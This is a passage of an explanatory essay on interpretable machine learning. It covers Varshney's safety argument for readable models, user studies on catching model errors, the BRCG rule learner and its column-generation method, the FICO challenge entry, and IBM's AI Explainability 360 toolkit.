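| Output | Human's cue | Positives | Negatives | Best decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
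| Low | Positive | 4 | 6 | Negative | 4 |
| Low | Negative | 1 | 24 | Negative | 1 |
| Middle | Positive | 12 | 3 | Positive | 3 |
| Middle | Negative | 3 | 12 | Negative | 3 |
| High | Positive | 24 | 1 | Positive | 1 |
| High | Negative | 6 | 4 | Positive | 4 |

With separate "low" and "middle" outputs, the team errs 16% of the time. If the two are merged into "no", a human with a positive cue who receives a "no" can't tell which one it was. The best decision is then "positive", which leads to errors in 9% of all cases, compared with 7% when the outputs were separate. The team's error rate rises to 18%, although the machine alone still errs 25% of the time. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how much they help a person.

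To prove this in general, Varshney and colleagues use Chernoff information, a measure of how easily one can tell two classes apart:

$$C=-\log\min_{0<\lambda<1}\sum_{u}p_u^{\,1-\lambda}q_u^{\,\lambda}$$

Here p<sub>u</sub> and q<sub>u</sub> are the probabilities of message u for positives and negatives. If the human could combine n independent messages and cues about the same case, the error probability would shrink roughly like e<sup>−nC</sup>. The proof treats the team's C as the sum of the machine's C and the human's C. In general, that sum is only an upper bound, because the machine and the human may reach their minimums at different values of λ, while the team must use one λ for both. In the example, the equation holds exactly for three messages but not for two.

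The conclusion about C still holds. For any λ, the team's sum is the product of the machine's sum and the human's. Splitting "no" into "low" and "middle" lowers the machine's sum at every λ and leaves the human's unchanged, so the minimum of the product falls and C rises.

The paper then concludes that the black box always gives a higher probability of error. This does not follow for a single decision, because a more detailed message never hurts an ideal decision-maker but doesn't always help. If the human's cue were right 95% of the time, for example, the best decision would be to follow it regardless of the machine's output, and the team would err 5% of the time with two messages or three.

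A bigger limitation is that the theorem gives no reason to prefer a directly interpretable model to an explained black box, only a reason to tell people more than "yes" or "no". Varshney and colleagues concede that a black box that reports a score in several levels would count as interpretable, and they include post hoc explanations of single predictions among their examples. A Boolean rule that outputs only its answer would count as a black box, unless the human also looks at which clauses are true.

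The theorem also assumes that people combine information perfectly. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect lies with help from a model that was 90% accurate, but they were only 76% accurate. Ideal decision-makers would have done at least as well as the model, since they could have copied its answers. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) note that many recent studies find that human-machine teams do worse than the machine alone.

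### Do people catch errors in models they can read?

The safety argument depends on people noticing what is wrong with a readable model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Some participants saw how much the formula added for each feature, and others saw only the predicted price, which was the same for both groups.

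The formula added 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The experiments tested whether people would correct this:

| Experiment | Participants | Setup | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harder to correct |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Harder to correct |
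| 3 | 1,000 | People first gave their own estimate | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Harder without the warning, no significant difference with it |

People who saw a formula with only two features best predicted its output, so they understood it better, but this didn't help them correct it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

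These results count against the idea that readability makes people better at judging individual cases. They are less relevant to Varshney's proposal, in which experts inspect a model before anyone uses it. The researchers did something similar when they chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the formula that it would overvalue bathrooms. The warning that removed the problem also resembles Varshney's safe-fail strategy, which sends rare combinations of features to a person to examine.

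More recent studies give mixed results:

- Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people predict hourly bike rentals. Some saw the curves of an additive model and others saw no explanation. The average error was 109 bikes with the curves and 116 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The authors calculate that reliably detecting such a small effect would take about 1,300 people, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit.
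- Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people a readable bike-rental model that they had deliberately trained on too little data. After practice with feedback, participants had an average error of 99 bikes, against 121 for the model. They identified 33% of the regions where the model was weak, when guessing would give 17%. There was no group with a black box, so the improvement may come from the feedback or from common sense about cycling.
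- In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), laypeople could change the concepts on which a model based its answer. They made more changes, and also reversed more of them, when the model was inaccurate. This suggests that they noticed something was wrong, though not that they always fixed it.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict a neural network's output from either the rules in a decision tree or numerical weights. Trees were more helpful for judging mushrooms and weights for judging wine, where the relationships were closer to linear. People also predicted less accurately when they had to recall a tree than when they could read it. A short rule is therefore not always the easiest kind of model to use, which is another reason to doubt that counting features measures interpretability.

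The pilot by Kruschel and colleagues comes closest to testing whether people can find a model's faults, and its participants missed about two-thirds of them. None of these studies had domain experts inspect and repair a model for a Type A decision. Daish and colleagues used a parole task with 48 non-experts, but they tested warnings about biased recommendations rather than readable models.

### Measuring how far a model can stray

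One reply to these findings is to automate part of the inspection. Wei and colleagues, with Varshney among the authors, compare a new model f with a reference model f<sub>0</sub> that experts already trust, and look for the input on which the two disagree most:

$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{C}}D\big(f(x),f_0(x)\big)$$

D measures the difference between the two outputs. The set 𝒞 contains every input the model might receive, however unlikely, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. This addresses epistemic uncertainty directly, because the result doesn't depend on how common an input is.

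Interpretable structure makes the maximum easier to find. A decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions, called leaves, and gives one answer in each. If the new tree has ten leaves and the reference has eight, at most 80 pairs of leaves overlap, so 80 comparisons are enough to cover every input. For an additive model, a program can often find the extreme value of each feature's curve separately. If a program can only query a black box, it has to search by trying inputs, with weaker guarantees on how close it gets to the true maximum.

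In a test on income data, the search revealed a strange dip in an additive model's curve for capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, probably a quirk of the data. In a mortgage example, the reference tree gave a low chance of approval to applicants whose debt payments exceeded 52% of their income, but the new model gave some of them a better chance because they had requested preapproval. The search draws attention to such cases, much as the warning did in the apartment experiment.

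A person still has to decide which model is right. In another mortgage case, Wei and colleagues suggest that the new model's answers may be better because the reference model is too crude. The method also needs a trustworthy reference model, which a new application may lack.

By 2022, Varshney's position had become more moderate. The 2016 papers treat directly interpretable models as inherently safe and say explained black boxes are not. Wei and colleagues still prefer interpretable models, but because they are easier to check, which is a matter of degree. They also obtain useful limits on the maximum deviation for random forests, which combine many trees and which they do not consider interpretable. They cite Varshney's book *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, published the same year, for the view that interpretable and explainable machine learning together are a key part of making models trustworthy.

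## From the rule papers to AI Explainability 360

While Varshney was arguing for readable models, two of his co-authors were looking for better ways to learn them. Sanjeeb Dash had worked with him on speeding up the one-clause method, and Dennis Wei had worked with him on the two-level rules. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) introduced the method that IBM later released as BRCG. Varshney is not an author of that paper.

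Dash and his co-authors criticize the 2016 algorithms because the user has to fix the number of clauses and because the linear program returns fractional answers that need rounding. The first criticism is a little harsh, since the 2016 program could switch off clauses, which made the fixed number a maximum. The second matters more, because once the program has split the problem into one-clause pieces and rounded each answer, there is no way to tell how much better the best possible rule would be. BRCG makes it possible to measure that gap on small datasets.

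### Choosing among whole clauses

The 2016 algorithms decide which features go into each clause. BRCG instead treats every possible clause as a single item that the rule either includes or leaves out. Let w<sub>k</sub> be 1 if the rule includes clause k and 0 if not. For an OR of ANDs, the program minimizes

$$\sum_{i\in P}\xi_i+\sum_{i\in Z}\sum_{k\in K_i}w_k$$

subject to

$$\xi_i+\sum_{k\in K_i}w_k\ge 1\;\;(i\in P),\qquad \sum_{k}c_kw_k\le C$$

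P and Z are the positive and negative samples, and K<sub>i</sub> is the set of clauses that are true of sample i. The error ξ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the rule misses positive sample i. The complexity c<sub>k</sub> of a clause is one plus its number of conditions, and C is the maximum total complexity the user allows. A rule can have as many clauses as fit within C.

Dash and colleagues call their objective the Hamming loss and say that the 2016 work minimizes it too. The two measures differ slightly, because the 2016 Hamming cost counts features to add or delete, while the new loss counts clauses. They are equal for negative samples. If three AND clauses wrongly accept a healthy person, the correction takes three added conditions or three removed clauses. The measures can differ for missed positives. If a patient fails two conditions of the nearest clause, the Hamming cost is 2, but the new loss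 is 1, since one suitable extra clause would fix the error. This change removes the minimum over clauses that made the 2016 problem non-convex.

The loss still counts some mistakes several times. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (Lawless, Dash and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can lead to arbitrarily bad rules. Suppose a hundred patients each need their own clause, and two healthy people satisfy all hundred clauses. A rule with every clause makes two mistakes, but each is counted a hundred times, so the loss is 200. The program therefore selects the empty rule, which makes 100 mistakes but has a loss of only 100.

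Such data seem to be rare in practice. On seven larger datasets, Lawless and colleagues selected rules from the same pool of clauses by minimizing either Hamming loss or the number of mistakes. Average test accuracy differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On the Adult dataset, minimizing Hamming loss took about 2 seconds, while minimizing the number of mistakes took about 279 seconds.

### How column generation works

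The remaining difficulty is the number of clauses. A dataset with 347 binary features allows more than 10<sup>104</sup> of them, so no computer could even list them all. Column generation works with a small pool of clauses and adds others only when they would help:

1. Solve the LP relaxation using only the clauses in the pool, which can start out empty.
2. Take two kinds of prices from the solution. The price μ<sub>i</sub> is roughly what the program would save if it no longer had to cover positive sample i, and λ is what it would save if C were one unit higher.
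3. Search all the other clauses for the one with the lowest reduced cost. With δ<sub>i</sub> equal to 1 if the clause is true of sample i, and c its complexity, this cost is

$$\sum_{i\in Z}\delta_i-\sum_{i\in P}\mu_i\delta_i+\lambda c$$

4. If the lowest reduced cost is negative, add the clause to the pool and go back to step 1. Otherwise stop, because no clause of any kind can improve the LP solution.
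5. Choose the final rule from the pool by integer programming, which allows only whole-number answers.

Suppose the data contain ten patients with a disease, and C is high enough not to matter. With an empty pool, the program misses all ten patients, and each has a dual value of 1. A clause that is true of six patients and one healthy person has a reduced cost of 1 − 6 = −5. Adding it to the pool lowers the objective from 10 to 5. The dual values of those six patients now add up to 1, while the other four patients still have a dual value of 1 each. A clause that covers five of the same six patients and one healthy person now has a reduced cost of at least 0, so it isn't added. A clause that covers three of the other four patients and one healthy person has a reduced cost of 1 − 3 = −2, and adding it lowers the objective to 3.

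Set covering also looks for clauses that cover the patients not yet covered, but it keeps every clause it picks. In column generation, a clause in the pool is only a candidate, and a later solution can give it a weight of zero.

The LP also shows how good a rule could possibly be. Any whole-number rule is a solution that the LP could have chosen, so no rule has a lower loss than the LP's optimum. If that optimum is 41.3, every rule has a loss of at least 42, and a user who has a rule with a loss of 43 knows that it is at most one unit from the best. If the program stops before step 4 is satisfied, a weaker bound holds:

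$$\lceil z+(C/2)\,z_{CG}\rceil$$

Here z is the last LP value and z<sub>CG</sub> is the lowest reduced cost still available. The factor C/2 is the largest possible number of clauses, since each clause has a complexity of at least 2.

These guarantees are limited. Lawless and colleagues prove that step 3 is NP-hard. Dash and colleagues could complete it on datasets with up to about two thousand samples and a few hundred binary features. On the blood transfusion data, they show that their rule is within 0.7% of the optimum when C is 15. On larger datasets, they use time limits, random subsets of the data and a quick search for clauses of up to five conditions, and they no longer get a useful bound. Any bound applies to the Hamming loss on the training data, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on new cases.

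### The comparison on 16 datasets

Dash and colleagues compared BRCG with the two 2016 algorithms and with Bayesian Rule Sets, a method by Tong Wang, Cynthia Rudin and others that selects from a list of frequently occurring clauses. They varied the complexity each method allowed and plotted accuracy against complexity. BRCG had the best curve on 8 of the 16 datasets, and no other method did on more than two.

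They then used cross-validation within the training data to choose the complexity setting for each 2016 algorithm and BRCG, and added RIPPER to the comparison. The table gives the average test error in percent for six of the datasets, with the complexity (clauses plus conditions) in brackets.

| Dataset | BRCG | Alternating minimization | Block coordinate descent | Bayesian Rule Sets | RIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
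| Heart disease | 21.1 (11.3) | 27.1 (11.5) | 25.8 (15.4) | 21.1 (24.0) | 20.7 (16.0) |
| Ionosphere | 10.0 (12.3) | 9.1 (16.0) | 8.5 (14.6) | 13.1 (12.0) | 12.0 (14.6) |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.0 (32.0) | 15.7 (24.9) | 18.5 (12.6) | 0.1 (32.0) | 1.8 (32.9) |
| MAGIC | 14.7 (93.0) | 19.3 (11.5) | 19.7 (9.0) | 17.5 (97.2) | 15.5 (177.3) |
| Musk | 4.4 (123.9) | 3.1 (101.3) | 7.9 (24.4) | 6.7 (33.9) | 4.1 (143.4) |
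| FICO credit data | 28.3 (13.3) | 28.8 (8.7) | 29.1 (4.8) | 28.8 (23.2) | 28.2 (88.1) |

Tic-tac-toe shows the benefit of searching all clauses. A player wins with three marks in any of eight lines, so the correct rule has eight clauses of three conditions each and a complexity of 32. BRCG found this rule every time, but the 2016 algorithms did not, even though they could use up to ten clauses.

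BRCG has lower error than alternating minimization on 11 of the 16 datasets and lower error than block coordinate descent on 13. But in each comparison, BRCG's rule is more complex on 13 datasets. On MAGIC, its rule has a complexity of 93, eight times that of alternating minimization, and few people would find it easy to read. The plots are therefore better evidence for BRCG than the errors alone, because they compare the methods at similar complexity.

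The results against RIPPER are a clearer advance on the 2016 results. BRCG has lower error on seven datasets and higher error on eight, but its rules are simpler on 14. The comparison also avoids the mistaken label in the Liver disorders data. Lawless and colleagues, who report the same results, explain that they predicted whether a person has more than two drinks, as the data's donors recommend. BRCG did best among the rule learners on this task, but was still wrong 40% of the time.

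### The FICO credit challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran an Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with data on about 10,000 applicants for home equity credit lines. Entrants had to predict who would repay and explain the predictions. The IBM team used BRCG and entered a rule that predicts good repayment if

- the applicant has at least 23 satisfactory accounts AND an external risk estimate of at least 70 AND a revolving balance of at most 63% of the credit limit, OR
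- the applicant has at most 22 satisfactory accounts AND an external risk estimate of at least 76 AND a revolving balance of at most 78% of the limit.

A higher risk estimate is better. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022) report in *AI Explainability 360* that the rule was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. FICO had data scientists use the explanations to predict the model's output without seeing its predictions. Their accuracy made up 70% of an entry's score and their speed 30%. The IBM entry took first place, but FICO did not disclose the scores, so the margin is unknown. This account comes from the team itself.

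A rule with six conditions suits this test very well, because anyone can reproduce its output by checking six numbers. Arya and colleagues conclude that human decision-makers may prefer such models, but the test measured how well and how fast people could predict a model's output. It did not measure which model they preferred or whether they noticed its faults. This rule has a fault, because one more satisfactory account can make an applicant fail it. An applicant with 22 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of 80 and a balance of 70% passes the second clause, but the same applicant with 23 satisfactory accounts fails both clauses.

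### The toolkit

IBM released AI Explainability 360, or AIX360, as open-source software in August 2019. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes the eight methods it had at launch. Varshney and Wei are among the paper's 20 authors.

| Method | Kind | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| BRCG | Directly interpretable | A two-level rule |
| Generalized linear rule models | Directly interpretable | A weighted sum of AND clauses |
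| TED | Self-explaining | A prediction with a reason, learned from reasons that people supply |
| ProfWeight | Post hoc, whole model | A simple model trained with help from a neural network |
| CEM | Post hoc, single decision | The features that are enough for a decision, and those whose absence it depends on |
| CEM-MAF | Post hoc, single decision | The same for complex images, in terms of recognizable attributes |
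| ProtoDash | Data, or post hoc for a single decision | Typical or similar cases |
| DIP-VAE | Data | Underlying features of images |

The 2013–2016 algorithms are not on the list. They influenced the toolkit through BRCG, which keeps their basic approach of using a linear program to balance errors against rule length, and through the people who worked on both.

Generalized linear rule models, which Wei and Dash developed with Tian Gao and Günlük, give each AND clause a weight and add up the weights of the clauses that hold. They can predict amounts, such as healthcare costs, as well as yes/no labels. They have the same drawback as boosted rules, and Arya and colleagues acknowledge that a model with tens of clauses may take real effort to understand. The toolkit combines the single-condition clauses into one curve per feature, so the user has to study only the longer clauses one by one.

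The toolkit replaces the published BRCG algorithm with a version called BRCG-light. The published algorithm needs an integer programming solver, such as IBM's commercial product CPLEX, and the toolkit's developers thought the cost would put users off. BRCG-light instead uses beam search both to find new clauses and to choose the final rule. Beam search starts with clauses of one condition, keeps the best few (five by default), extends each by another condition, and repeats. BRCG-light also penalizes complexity instead of setting a limit on it.

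Arya and colleagues found that, on 15 of the datasets from 2018, BRCG-light performed worse on average than the published version but better than the 2016 algorithms and Bayesian Rule Sets. BRCG-light also lacks the published version's guarantee, which is the bigger loss. Its beam search can miss a helpful clause, so users of the toolkit do not learn how far their rule is from the best one.

### Different explanations for different people

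Varshney had argued in 2016 that explaining a black box afterwards does not make it inherently safe. Three years later he co-authored AI Explainability 360, a toolkit that includes several methods for explaining black boxes afterwards. He and his co-authors justified the range of methods by arguing that different people need different explanations. A doctor may want to see similar patients, a rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, and a regulator wants to understand the whole system. To help people choose a method, the toolkit includes a taxonomy, a short series of questions about whether they want to understand the data or a model, whether they want to understand one decision or all of them, and whether the model is already readable.

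In the authors' main example, a bank wants to keep a complex loan-approval process. A loan officer uses ProtoDash to find earlier applicants similar to the current one, a rejected applicant gets reasons from CEM, and an executive gets an overview from ProfWeight. The executive could also use BRCG, trained on the complex model's predictions instead of real repayments. BRCG is then a post hoc method, and Varshney's objection applies to its rule too, because the bank's decisions still come from the complex model.

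The reply is a good reason to offer several forms of explanation, but it doesn't answer the safety argument. If a bank used the FICO rule itself, the executive could read it, and a rejected applicant could see which conditions to meet. Similar cases would still be useful, and ProtoDash can find them for a readable model too. In the example, the bank needs post hoc methods because it has already decided to keep its complex process.

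Arya and colleagues report a case from the toolkit's first two years in which a chip manufacturer wanted a small decision tree that its engineers could read. ProfWeight used a neural network to improve the tree's performance by about 13%. The engineers then controlled some of the tree's top features more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. This fits Varshney's argument, since the engineers worked with a readable model.

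In the other case, a large company used CEM to explain how a language model sorted customer complaints. Experts found about 80% of its explanations for misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method, and felt this helped build trust. But an explanation of a mistake can sound reasonable without accurately describing the model, and the experts' ratings don't measure that accuracy.

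### Adoption

In September 2020, LF AI (2020), the Linux Foundation's organization for open-source AI (now the LF AI & Data Foundation), announced that it had accepted AIX360 as an incubation project, along with IBM's toolkits for fairness and for defending models against attacks. Its project list still listed AIX360 at the incubation stage in April 2024, although the toolkit for defending models had graduated.

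By 9 September 2021, the toolkit had 26,218 downloads and 923 stars, a kind of bookmark on the code-sharing site GitHub. IBM had also built it into its commercial product Cloud Pak for Data. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, counted 1,623 stars in October 2024, and SourcePulse's *AIX360 by Trusted-AI* showed 1,810 in May 2026, so interest has continued to grow, but slowly. PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* page listed version 0.3.0 as the current release in May 2026, up from 0.2.1 in 2021.

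These figures don't show how many people use the rule learners, but an outside contribution suggests that someone does. Floid Gilbert wrote a tool that picks better thresholds for BRCG and generalized linear rule models by first training decision trees.

### Later rule learners

In 2018 Malioutov and Kuldeep Meel took a different approach from BRCG and expressed rule learning as a MaxSAT problem, which means finding yes/no choices that satisfy as many logical conditions as possible. Their method still fixes the number of clauses in advance, but it counts actual mistakes and needs no rounding. BoolXAI, an open-source library from the investment company Fidelity, goes beyond two-level rules and allows conditions such as "at least 3 of these 5", similar to the checklists that Malioutov and Varshney had studied with Emad.

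Lawless and colleagues extended BRCG to limit differences in error rates between groups. A bank could require, for example, that the share of good borrowers it wrongly rejects differ by at most two percentage points between men and women. This takes two linear constraints on the errors ξ<sub>i</sub>, plus one for each positive sample. Without the per-sample constraints, the program could make the groups look equal by counting some good borrowers as rejected when the rule accepts them. The method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than three other methods on two of the three datasets tested. When the allowed difference was below 2.5 points, it did best on all three.

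One of their examples predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Without a fairness limit, the rule has a test accuracy of 67.2%, and its error rates for Black and white defendants differ by up to 22 percentage points. With the limit, accuracy falls to 65.1% and the largest gap to 3.4 points. The fairer rule has two clauses, one for defendants who are not Black and one for Black men, so it never predicts that a Black woman will reoffend. Lawless and colleagues say that neither rule ever does, but the first clause of the original rule applies to everyone. Adding the fairness limit therefore introduced the omission, which anyone can see by reading the two clauses.

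They also warn that small changes in the training data can produce a different rule. A bank or court that retrains its model would therefore have to read and check the new rule each time.
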